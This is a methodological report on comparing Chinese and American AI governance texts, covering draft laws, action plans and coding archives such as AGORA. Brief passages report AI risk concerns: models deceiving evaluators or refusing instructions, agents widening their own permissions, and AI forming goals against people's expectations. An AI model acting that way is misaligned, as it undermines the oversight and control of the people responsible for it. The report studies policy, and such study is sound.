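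### Whether a comparison should include them

The study of 44 documents made an exception to its rules to include both drafts. This is defensible because official statements about a Chinese AI law usually consist of a sentence or two in a work plan, while the scholars' drafts set out who would regulate whom, by what procedure and with what deadlines. The drafts are probably the best public evidence of which options Chinese legal experts take seriously.

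DigiChina's editors write that the influence of scholars' drafts is sometimes visible in the official draft that the NPC publishes for comment, and the European Chinese Law Research Hub calls such drafts "typically first steps towards legislative action". The Model AI Law's drafters had government funding and told the Hub that they kept in constant contact with regulators.

China's privacy law shows that scholars' connections to government don't guarantee that their draft will shape the final law. A government office asked a CASS team to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. When officials returned to it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the old draft was no longer suitable, and little of it is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The Model AI Law's drafters don't describe receiving a direct government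 request like the one the CASS team had.

Draft laws are also a biased sample of expert opinion, because scholars who doubt that China needs a general AI law have little reason to write one. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, told the Chinese legal affairs newspaper Legal Daily in July 2026 that he favours rules for particular sectors now and a general law once conditions are ripe. Zhi said the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and the results of existing regulation. The Model AI Law therefore cannot represent the view of CASS as a whole.

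Even that opinion is hard to attribute in English. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) runs extracts from the interview as continuous prose, without showing which sentences came from Zhi and which from Dai Xin of Peking University. According to an editor's note, the views are not necessarily the newspaper's, but a coder who skipped the note might take the article for a state newspaper's position.

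If an official draft appears, researchers can compare it with the scholars' drafts to test their influence. They should leave out anything that Chinese rules already required. The Model AI Law's drafters told the European Chinese Law Research Hub that they took the duty to label AI content from the existing rules on generative AI, so the same duty in an official draft would not be evidence of the scholars' influence. A National AI Office or a permit list would be much better evidence.

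### The official AI law

The State Council announced in its 2023 legislative work plan that it would prepare a draft AI law for the NPC Standing Committee. The wording has changed several times since.

| Date | Source | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | State Council work plan | A draft AI law for the NPC Standing Committee |
| 2024 | State Council work plan | The same item again |
| 2025 | State Council work plan | Legislation for the "sound development" of AI, with no draft law listed |
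| 11 May 2026 | State Council work plan | Faster "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI |
| 31 July 2026 | Planning agency's spokesperson | Faster progress on the AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning agency official | Faster "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation |

Zhang Linghan argued in a Legal Daily commentary that the draft AI law's disappearance from the annual plan in 2025 was not a retreat. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) translates the commentary at length. Zhang read the new wording as a plan to coordinate a general AI law with laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors. Zhang also pointed out that China adopted a stamp tax law and revised its company law although neither project had appeared in every annual plan. These examples show that a project can survive being left off the plan, but they don't show that the AI law would. Zhang had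 co-written a draft of that law and so had a stake in its future.

The wording changed from "sound" in 2025 to "healthy" in 2026 only in translation, since the Chinese phrase is *jiankang fazhan* in both years. The new word in 2026 was "comprehensive", but the wording still doesn't necessarily mean a single statute, because the Chinese *lifa* (立法) can mean one law, several laws or the work of making them. The July statement did refer to an "AI law", at least according to the news site TMTPost's summary.

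Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the innovation department of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, made the latest promise at a press conference on 3 November. Wang said China would speed up comprehensive legislation and laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin added that China still had no unified national law specifically on AI.

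However, the planning agency needs the NPC or its Standing Committee to pass a law. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions before voting. In its 2026 plan, quoted by Legal Daily, it told the relevant bodies to hurry with research and drafting, and said it would consider the results "as circumstances allow". That wording has hardly changed from the 2025 plan, although the executive has become more insistent. By early December 2026 the government did not appear to have published an official draft.

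Scholars have continued to write their own drafts. 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), from Caixin's Chinese site, reports that four institutes, most of them at Zhejiang University, released an expert draft in October. Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, with new rules for AI agents. According to Yang (杨, 2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, version 2.0 would bar an agent from widening its own permissions by reinterpreting its task, and a user's consent alone would not entitle the agent to operate on another company's platform. Together with the Model AI Law's three versions and the draft of March 2024, these two drafts make six Chinese "AI laws", none of them official.

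### American bills that never pass

American corpora have a similar problem with bills. A bill has more formal standing than a scholars' draft because a legislator has introduced it and colleagues can vote on it, but most bills fail. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required companies to assess their automated decisions. Members of Congress introduced it in both chambers in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so a database could hold six documents, though none became law.

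Suppose an American corpus contains 20 statutes and 80 bills, and one of the statutes requires licences for AI, as would 24 of the bills. A researcher could report that 25 percent of the American documents include a licensing requirement, although only 5 percent of the statutes do. If the Chinese corpus consisted mostly of rules in force, the researcher would be comparing American proposals with Chinese law.

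Even when a bill becomes law, an earlier version can mislead researchers because the text may have changed before enactment. In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. When Geopolitechs described the debate in June, the outcome was uncertain. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and the rest of the bill became law. A researcher who saved the House text and later changed its status to "enacted" would wrongly record the ban as law.

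Bills that never become law can be useful evidence of what legislators want. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models, but the governor vetoed it. The following year he signed a narrower law by the same senator, which kept some of SB 1047's ideas. SB 1047 belongs in a study of political support for AI safety rules, but not in a count of companies' legal duties.

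Congress posts bills when members introduce them, while Chinese ministries usually draft in private until they ask for comments. In 2025 Quan Heng, a deputy from Shanghai, and several other NPC deputies formally proposed an AI law with four levels of risk, including a category of prohibited practices. According to Geopolitechs, Legal Daily reported the main points but the full text is not public. As a result, collections that include the scholars' drafts are missing this proposal, although it came from members of the legislature.

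These distinctions also matter in American politics. Geopolitechs reports that some companies and others in the US policy debate cite China's lack of a general AI law as a reason not to regulate strictly at home. Someone who mistook a scholars' draft for a government bill could instead argue that China was about to regulate more strictly than the United States.

### An essay in the Party's journal

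*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essays can have great political weight, but they have no legal force. On 16 November 2026 it published an essay on the risks of AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten humanity's survival.

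According to Sheehan, no outlet with as much authority as this Party journal had used such strong language about existential risk before. Chinese scientists had expressed similar fears, and TC260's safety framework had covered models that deceive evaluators or refuse instructions, but a Party journal has a different standing from either. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and notes that it doesn't call for slower development.

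Specialists in Chinese politics consider an article's byline and its place in the issue, because *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi Jinping, articles by ministers, commentaries from its own editors and essays by scholars, and these differ greatly in authority. Republication by People's Daily or Xinhua is a further sign of official backing. The best evidence that the leadership has adopted the warning would be the same phrases appearing later in Party decisions, work plans or regulations. Until then, the essay shows only that a journal under close Party control considered the warning fit to print.

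The essay's publication date is weak evidence that it was meant as a signal to Washington. It appeared on the 16th, three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, but *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month.

The translation "intelligence explosion" also needs checking. In English, it is a technical term for AI that improves itself faster and faster, but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand the original phrase, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as an "intelligence burst". A coder should not record a belief in runaway self-improvement from that phrase alone. The warning about human survival is explicit and can have its own code.

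### Coding five texts

The table records status separately from legal force, because a document can be final and official without binding any company.

| Text | Author | Status | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, version 1.0 | CASS research team | Scholars' draft, since revised | None | August 2023 |
| AI Law, scholars' draft | Seven named experts | Scholars' draft | None | 16 March 2024 |
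| California's SB 1047 | State senator; passed by the legislature | Vetoed | None | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| Legislative work plan for 2026 | State Council | Final | Directs government work; no duties for companies | 11 May 2026 |
| Essay on AI risk | Published in *Qiushi* | Final | None, though politically weighty | 16 November 2026 |

A single column marked "enacted" or "not enacted" would group the scholars' drafts with SB 1047 and have no sensible place for the *Qiushi* essay. Separate columns let a researcher select texts that suit the question. None of the five texts belongs in a study of what companies must do, but all five could be used in a study of which ideas are circulating, as long as the results name each text's author. For example, a CASS team proposed permits for listed AI products, so it would be inaccurate to write that China proposed them.

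## The American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, and three days later China presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Both were official and final, and neither created duties for companies, but they are still a poor match. The American plan is mainly a strategy for the US government, while the Chinese one is a diplomatic proposal to other countries. Commentators soon compared them, mostly as evidence that the United States wants to compete over AI and China wants to cooperate, but part of that contrast comes from the plans' different purposes.

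### The two texts

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Three of President Trump's advisers signed the introduction, which says the plan sets goals for "near-term execution by the Federal government". The text fills 23 pages, though some commentators give 28 because they count the cover and blank pages. Its 30 headings fall under three "pillars". The innovation pillar covers cutting regulation, supporting open models and spreading AI through government and the armed forces. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, electricity and chip factories. The diplomacy and security pillar covers exports of American AI, controls on chips and tests of frontier models.

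The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the plan's "Recommended Policy Actions" as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. A coder who looked only at the verbs could miss this, because some of the actions begin with "Require" or "Mandate". One would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, but an agency still has to create that requirement. Three executive orders accompanied the plan and put parts of it into effect, including the export programme and faster permits for data centres.

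The Chinese text is much shorter. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) has 13 points and about 1,500 words in English. It calls on "all parties", including governments, companies and individual citizens, to build digital infrastructure, share data, support open-source software, save energy and help developing countries use AI. One point deals with safety and another with the United Nations.

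The Chinese plan's issuer is harder to identify. The text appeared in the name of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), Premier Li Qiang announced it. Liu (2025), a commentator in China Daily, wrote in *A new paradigm* that China and "global partners" had initiated it jointly. However, Graham Webster, the editor of DigiChina, pointed out in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that no other government or organisation signed it. A coder should therefore record it as a Chinese government proposal. Webster added that it does not commit Beijing to anything specific.

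### Competition against cooperation

Mok (2025) wrote in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* that the plans "could not be more different" and called the Chinese approach a charm offensive. Webster also saw a stark difference, between an American effort to beat China and a Chinese offer to work together. Much in the texts supports this. The American introduction describes a race for "global dominance", and later passages discuss how to keep advanced chips from adversaries. The Chinese plan calls AI an international public good and names no rival.

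Both commentators also knew they were comparing different kinds of text. Mok wrote that the Chinese plan was for an international audience and that China's competitive strategy was in other documents. Webster noticed several parallels, including support for open models and upgrading industry. He also thought both plans might show some awareness of job losses. The American plan does, with proposals for retraining and a research hub on AI and work. The Chinese plan doesn't mention jobs, which is unsurprising in a text about relations between countries.

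Some details in Mok's article don't match the documents. Mok says the Chinese plan came out only in Chinese, but the foreign ministry's English version is dated 26 July, the day of the launch. Mok also writes that the American plan "mandates" limits on federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules, but the plan only recommends them. Mok expects China to move AI standards into the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, leaving companies and civil society little say. The Chinese plan supports that agency, but it also supports two standards bodies outside the UN and stresses the role of industry. The plan is therefore weak evidence for Mok's view of China's intentions, though that view may be right.

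The American plan appears to give safety more attention than the Chinese plan does, although the Chinese plan is the more cooperative document. By a fairly generous count, six of the American plan's 30 headings deal with the safety or security of AI: interpretability and control, evaluations, secure design, incident response, national-security risks in frontier models, and biosecurity. One of the Chinese plan's 13 points is about safety, and two others mention safety assessments. The American passages are also more specific. They propose that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lead tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Chinese point calls for risk assessment, testing, emergency response and measures against misuse, but doesn't name a particular catastrophe.

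### A Chinese text for the Chinese economy

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 are a better match for the American plan. In them, the council tells provincial governments and ministries how to spread AI through the economy, and puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, in charge of coordination. Readers can compare the two texts on how each government wants AI to promote growth, what it says about safety, how it treats rivals, and who it thinks should make international rules.

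The two texts have a lot in common on growth. The Chinese opinions set targets of over 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The American plan sets no such targets, but it also describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck. It calls for a "try-first" culture, with special zones where companies can test AI quickly, and the Chinese opinions call for more tolerance of trial and error. Both support open models, more computing power and training for workers. They differ mainly in method. The White House wants to remove rules that hold back private companies, whereas the State Council also relies on state investment, public procurement and instructions to officials.

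In CSET's translation of the opinions, China will "take the lead" by 2027 in integrating AI with six fields, such as science and public services. This could mean ahead of other countries or just ahead of the rest of the Chinese economy. A coder should check the Chinese text before recording the phrase as an ambition to beat other countries.

The last of the opinions' 14 numbered sections covers *anquan*. It lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias as risks and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over AI, so in this pair the American text covers severe risks more fully. Chinese officials addressed such risks elsewhere, in the safety framework that TC260 updated the following month.

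Unlike the American plan, the opinions do not name a rival. But they call for breakthroughs in AI chips, a goal that American export controls have made more urgent, and for using AI to protect national security. Other Chinese writers are more direct. *China's AI Strategy*, an essay Di wrote for a Renmin University report in September 2025, urged China to adopt a "land-grabbing" mentality, with the state using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. Di is an academic who often meets officials, so the essay is evidence of competitive thinking among Chinese policy experts but not of government policy.

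The opinions repeat the diplomatic plan's position that the UN should be the main channel for international AI governance. The State Council gave this message to its own officials too, so it is unlikely to be only a slogan for foreigners.

### An American text for foreign partners

The closest American counterpart to the Chinese diplomatic plan came 11 months later. In June 2026 the State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, 35 economies signed a separate text alongside the summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the statement.

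The statement is about a page long, and its tone is similar to the Chinese plan's. The signatories want "shared prosperity and progress", joint research and cross-border investment, and they name no rival. Someone who compared it with the "AI Plus" opinions could conclude that America cooperates while China plans for itself, the reverse of what commentators concluded in 2025.

The statement and the Chinese plan differ on safety and rules. The statement refers to "secure and trusted" AI but does not discuss risks from AI systems. It supports regulation that favours innovation and does not mention the UN, which the Chinese plan treats as the main forum.

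A diplomatic text may be written with a rival in mind even if it doesn't name one. The Pax Silica Declaration of December 2025, attached to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), does not name China, but it criticizes "non-market practices", overcapacity and dumping. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative's aim as competing with China. Similarly, the Chinese plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" probably refers in part to American export controls.

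The table shows what happens to four conclusions that a reader might draw from the July 2025 plans.

| Conclusion | American plan and "AI Plus" opinions | Joint Statement and Chinese diplomatic plan | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth:** America wants it for itself, China wants to share it | No, both seek growth at home | No, both offer shared growth | No |
| **Safety:** China pays more attention to it | No, the American text covers more severe risks | Yes, only the Chinese text has a section on it | Depends on the pair |
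| **Rivals:** only America writes about them | Yes | No, neither text names one | Only in the domestic texts |
| **International rules:** only China wants the UN to lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is also good evidence outside these documents that the two countries differ over the UN. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI by consensus, and that China co-chairs a group of some 80 countries and UN entities working on AI capacity. Webster suggests that China likes the UN partly because it has a veto there. That explanation is limited, because the veto applies only in the Security Council, and much of the UN's work on AI takes place in the General Assembly.

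The clearest American statement comes from Trump's science adviser, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for its "atmosphere of fear". The Chinese plan supports that body by name, so the two governments disagree about a specific institution as well as general philosophy. The United States still endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

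### Matching documents by function and audience

Researchers should match documents by function and audience before comparing their content. For each document, they can record who issued it, who is expected to act on it, its purpose and its publication date. They should pair documents using only this information, because someone who has already read both countries' documents for content can choose a pair that gives the answer they want.

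Kratsios's speech, like the Joint Statement, addresses foreign partners, but in it he calls America the only AI "superpower" willing and able to empower other countries and offers models without "embedded political orthodoxies". Using the speech instead of the Joint Statement in the foreign-facing pair would have changed the comparison by showing rivalry on the American side. The Joint Statement is the better match for a formal Chinese proposal, while the speech would be better compared with a speech by a Chinese official.

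Some documents have more than one function. The third pillar of the American plan is largely foreign policy, so a researcher could separate it from the other two and compare it with the section on global cooperation in the "AI Plus" opinions. This would compare American plans to build an alliance and resist Chinese influence with Chinese plans to work through the UN and help developing countries.

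No two documents match exactly. The Chinese diplomatic plan is one government's proposal, whereas 35 parties had to accept the Joint Statement, and negotiation may have removed its sharper language. The two were also published 11 months apart, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between them reflects the countries or a change over time.

Sometimes a document has no counterpart in the other country, and a researcher has to describe it alone. The gap may be informative. The Trump administration, for example, has no plan for a UN-led system of AI governance because it opposes one. Matching documents can also lead a researcher to explain away real differences between them. The White House knew other governments would read its plan, so putting "Winning the Race" on the cover was a choice about diplomacy as well as domestic policy.

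### The main documents of 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued two directives on AI and security. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June still gave "global AI dominance" as an aim alongside voluntary access to models before release. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed three days later. It tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a Biden-era memorandum.

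Readers disagree about whether these documents show more caution. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in both. The title of EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) gives the opposite view of the memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

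The memorandum has passages that support each side. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make the best models available "without delay". It also requires testing, makes commanders accountable and gives priority to research on keeping AI reliable and controllable. A researcher can determine whether it removes guardrails only by comparing it with the memorandum it replaced.

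Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments are starting to converge on safety and security, even as mistrust between them grows. Xiao cites the June directives and Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Xi made safety one of his four main themes and said that AI must always remain under human control.

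This is another mismatched pair, but this time the mismatch may exaggerate agreement. The American directives give orders to agencies, while Xi was addressing an international audience. The two sides also mean different things by control. In the memorandum, control applies to suppliers and enemies as much as to AI. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but it also says that no company or adversary should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump and Xi's agreement in May to start official talks on AI is better evidence for Xiao's argument.

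China published two more international plans at the 2026 conference. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports that the NDRC and other departments issued one with eight areas of action, including data, computing power, talent and governance. The other came out under the joint guidance of the industry ministry and again used a UN agreement as its framework, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization that month. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the NDRC's plan the new organization's "to-do list", although the plan does not name the organization.

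The NDRC's plan is probably a firmer sign of what China will do than the 2025 diplomatic plan, because the agency also runs the "AI Plus" programme at home. According to LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), China intends to extend cooperation under "AI Plus" to other countries. A good American comparison is the export programme Kratsios described in India, which offers developing countries loans, technical volunteers and help for their own AI companies. Both governments are therefore trying to spread their technology abroad and presenting this as help for other countries.

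The biggest change in the 2026 documents is on safety, which now has a larger place in American security policy than the 2025 language might have suggested. The position on rivals has changed less, since the memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. The two governments have moved further apart in practice on international rules, because each now has its own grouping. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration by August. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see China's new organisation as a response to Pax Silica.

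The memorandum is hard to pair with a Chinese document because Chinese directives on military AI are rarely public. Comparing it with a civilian text such as the "AI Plus" opinions would make the United States look more focused on military AI than China simply because it publishes more about its armed forces.

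## An archive of AI laws made up mostly of American texts

A study that takes its documents from an existing archive also has that archive's gaps. AGORA, whose categories Siddiqui and colleagues adapted for their study, holds more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and policies from around the world, most of them American. Its staff publish their rules for choosing and coding documents, so outsiders can work out why American texts predominate and how that affects a comparison with China.

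### What qualifies and who checks it

AGORA covers laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains that a text need not use the words "artificial intelligence". A rule on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify, but a bill that mentions AI only in its opening findings does not.

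The word "directly" excludes general laws that affect AI without being about it, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A federal regulation applying that act to discriminatory AI would be included. This keeps the archive manageable, but it leaves out much of the law that an American would use against an AI company, such as tort and securities law, so AGORA understates American law even though most of its texts are American.

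One person, the screener, decides whether a document is in scope, consulting colleagues in difficult cases. The screener also finds the official text, records who issued it and when, and usually divides it into segments. According to the *Documentation* of the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project that runs the archive, a language model then drafts summaries. A human annotator revises them and tags each segment. A second annotator reviews the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first.

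Records go online as soon as the screener has finished, so some contain coding that nobody has checked. AGORA's entry for TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has ten risk tags and 18 strategy tags, all awaiting validation. The entry also lists the framework as "enacted", though it is voluntary. AGORA's only statuses are "proposed", "enacted" and "defunct", and "enacted" covers any final document that is in effect or soon will be. A count of Chinese texts marked "enacted" would therefore include voluntary guidance as well as law.

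When a large law deals with AI in only a few places, AGORA counts each AI provision as a separate document. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual American defence law, and the archive has collections of its AI provisions for every fiscal year from 2021 to 2026. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions are about AI throughout, so they would count as one document despite having 14 numbered sections. Some of the American majority is therefore a result of how AGORA counts documents.

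### The codebook

The codebook has 77 codes in five branches.

| Branch | What it records | Origin of the categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | Features of AI systems that make harm more likely | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Bias |
| Harms | Consequences the document is meant to prevent | CSET's categories for AI incidents | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | Means of dealing with AI | AGORA's leaders, during the first months of coding | Evaluation |
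| Incentives | Rewards and penalties for compliance | Common provisions in AI laws | Access to business opportunities |
| Applications | Sectors where people use AI | A list of industries from research on AI investment | Transportation |

Annotators get a definition for most codes, plus sample passages and keywords for the more complex ones. Arnold and colleagues print samples that include provisions about the Secretary of Defense and the Coast Guard. They acknowledge that they all worked at American institutions, that this shaped the codebook, and that they had not fully tested it on other countries' documents. The codebook might fit TC260's requirements for generative AI badly, for example, because their list of risks includes incitement to separatism, which has no counterpart in NIST's framework. An annotator has to code that risk under the nearest American category or leave it uncoded.

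Annotators also code only "operative" text, meaning text with practical effect, and ignore explanatory preambles. That distinction is fairly clear in a statute but harder to draw in a Chinese plan, where a provincial official may act on a general principle stated near the beginning.

Arnold and colleagues tested the coding on 21 documents from various jurisdictions. Two separate teams, each with an annotator and a validator, applied all 77 codes to every document. They report average agreement of 91.4 on Guilford's G and 0.83 on Gwet's AC1. For the least reliable code, the figures are 71.4 and 0.43.

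These figures are probably mislabeled. For a yes-or-no code, G is twice the observed agreement minus one. If 91.4 and 71.4 are percentages of agreement, G would be 2 × 0.914 − 1 = 0.83 on average and 2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.43 at worst, which are the figures given for AC1.

Cohen's kappa would be lower than the raw agreement rate, because most codes do not apply to most documents and two teams will often agree on "no". The average document had about 10 of the 77 codes, or 13 percent. If both teams applied codes at that rate, they would agree 77 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.63, which is respectable for such a long codebook. But the result combines all jurisdictions, so it does not show whether annotators agree as well on Chinese texts as on American ones.

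### The number of Chinese documents

AGORA had over 330 documents at its launch in July 2024 and over 1,000 by April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The documentation gives no number or share for China, though other figures set an upper limit.

By July 2024 annotators had finished 168 documents, of which 140 were American federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. The other 28 came from American states and localities, China's central government and the European Commission. The best guide to the archive's makeup in 2026 is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, which uses 684 federal documents from the archive, or roughly two-thirds of the total. China's share must be smaller than the remaining third, and is probably much smaller, because that third also includes American states, companies, international bodies and all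 other countries.

Anyone can download the data and count the Chinese texts, but the total may depend on how they count. One table assigns each issuing authority to a country. The entry for TC260's framework attributes it to "an authority not tracked by name", so a count by authority could miss it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *ETO AGORA*, the archive's home page, also offers a collection called "Chinese law and policy", which would be a useful check. A published count should also give the version of the data. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by 16 June.

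The imbalance follows from how the Observatory selects texts. It tries to include all federal laws and regulations since 2020, whether enacted or only proposed, but collects Chinese texts ad hoc and warns that they may not be representative. A federal bill with no chance of passing therefore qualifies automatically, while a binding Chinese rule is included only if someone selects it. The 2024 launch announcement, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy*, described "a particular focus on China". That description can still be accurate if the archive has more texts from China than from other foreign countries, but far fewer than from the United States.

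### How a Chinese text gets in

A text can enter the archive only after someone notices it. For American federal documents, screeners regularly check Congress.gov and the Federal Register, which are official and searchable. For other documents, they also use researchers' informal lists, including lists of Chinese AI rules. Omissions in these lists can carry over into the archive, such as the national laws missing from the zh-ai-community index. For China, the Observatory says it prioritizes central government documents, which would leave out the many provincial plans that Zeng counted.

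The screener then has to obtain the official text. Late publication of Chinese standards can delay this, as can a government page that does not open outside China. AGORA records when staff retrieved each text and marks documents whose text they could not retrieve in machine-readable form. A researcher can use these fields to look for Chinese documents lost at this step, but documents that no screener recorded will not appear in them.

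Arnold and colleagues write that the archive focuses on English-language documents, so a Chinese text usually needs an English version to be included. Research organisations such as CSET, DigiChina and Concordia AI supply some of these versions, and Chinese bodies such as TC260 and the foreign ministry supply others.

Research centres presumably translate what they expect foreign policy specialists to read, and Chinese ministries translate what they want foreigners to see. Both habits favour documents on safety, national strategy and international cooperation over those with fewer likely readers abroad, such as China's April 2025 rules on AI weather services. The documents available in English could therefore make Chinese policy look more concerned with grand strategy than it is.

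The zh-ai-community index offers English summaries of untranslated documents. A summary shows that a document exists, but a coder cannot use it to classify individual passages. Machine translation makes the lack of published translations a less serious problem than it was in 2024, provided that someone who reads Chinese checks the result.

### MIT's AI Governance Map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues AI risks, has used a language model to classify the whole archive. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) began with over 950 documents. The current version uses a copy of AGORA from 23 March 2026.

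The model reads each document and scores how fully it covers 24 risks and 14 economic sectors. For risks, the scores are:

- 1 if the document does not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures
- 3 if it describes measures against the risk in detail, usually in at least a paragraph.

To count as covering a risk, a document has to address the risk itself. A law that sets up a regulator, for instance, covers "governance failure" only if it also describes how the regulator might fail.

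Before classifying the archive, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET, whose staff took part, reports that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six documents came from American jurisdictions, so the comparison did not test how well the model handles Chinese texts, even in English translation.

Six documents are also too few to test 24 categories. In the 684 federal documents, the model found an average of just under four of the 24 risks per document. At that rate, six documents would contain about 23 mentions of risks, roughly one per category. A model could do well overall and still be poor at recognising some of the risks. The MIT group is carrying out a larger validation study and uses spot-checks to find misclassifications.

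Governance failure was first on CSET's list of the most covered risks in the pilot, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now carries a note that the model does not classify this category reliably enough for anyone to use that result. The September 2026 study of federal documents, which shares several authors with the MIT project, nevertheless counts 267 documents that mention governance failure and rates 107 of them as covering it well. The note is undated, so the group may have improved the classification, but the study does not discuss the problem.

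An appendix to the same study swaps the definitions of two categories, the one for fraud and scams and the one for cyberattacks and weapons. If the error is only in the appendix, the results are unaffected. If the model received the swapped definitions, the study's counts of 160 documents on fraud and 112 on cyberattacks and weapons may also be swapped.

The documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* are predominantly American, written in English and proposed by government, and most are federal. The *AI Governance Map* therefore cautions readers against treating its patterns as representative of AI governance worldwide. It adds that the model tends to overestimate coverage when a text contains general governance language.

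Elsewhere on its site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the emphasis on model safety shows what "legislators" are willing to devote attention and resources to. Because the corpus is mostly American, most of those legislators must be members of the US Congress. Readers can avoid this kind of slip by using the site's preset charts, which include a breakdown of each risk by jurisdiction.

### One percentage for two countries

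Suppose an archive contains 900 American and 100 Chinese documents, and a researcher counts how many address a certain topic.

| | American | Chinese | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Documents on the topic | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Share | 20% | 60% | 24% |

The pooled figure of 24 percent is close to the American share but far from the Chinese one, so the statement that "24 percent of AI governance documents address the topic" would be roughly accurate only for the American documents.

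The pooled figure can also change even if neither country's policy changes. If the archive added 200 more Chinese documents with the same 60 percent share, the pooled figure would rise to 30 percent. A reader who compared the two versions could mistake the rise for growing worldwide interest in the topic. AGORA plans to add more Chinese texts, so its users could face this problem.

Reporting the countries separately solves both problems. If a study needs a single figure, it can weight the documents so that each country counts equally. Each Chinese document then counts nine times as much as an American one, and the result is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 percent. This figure is the average of the two countries' percentages rather than the share of all documents, and it still describes neither country. Weighting also magnifies mistakes in classifying the Chinese documents. One such mistake would change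 the pooled figure by 0.1 percentage points but the weighted figure by 0.5.

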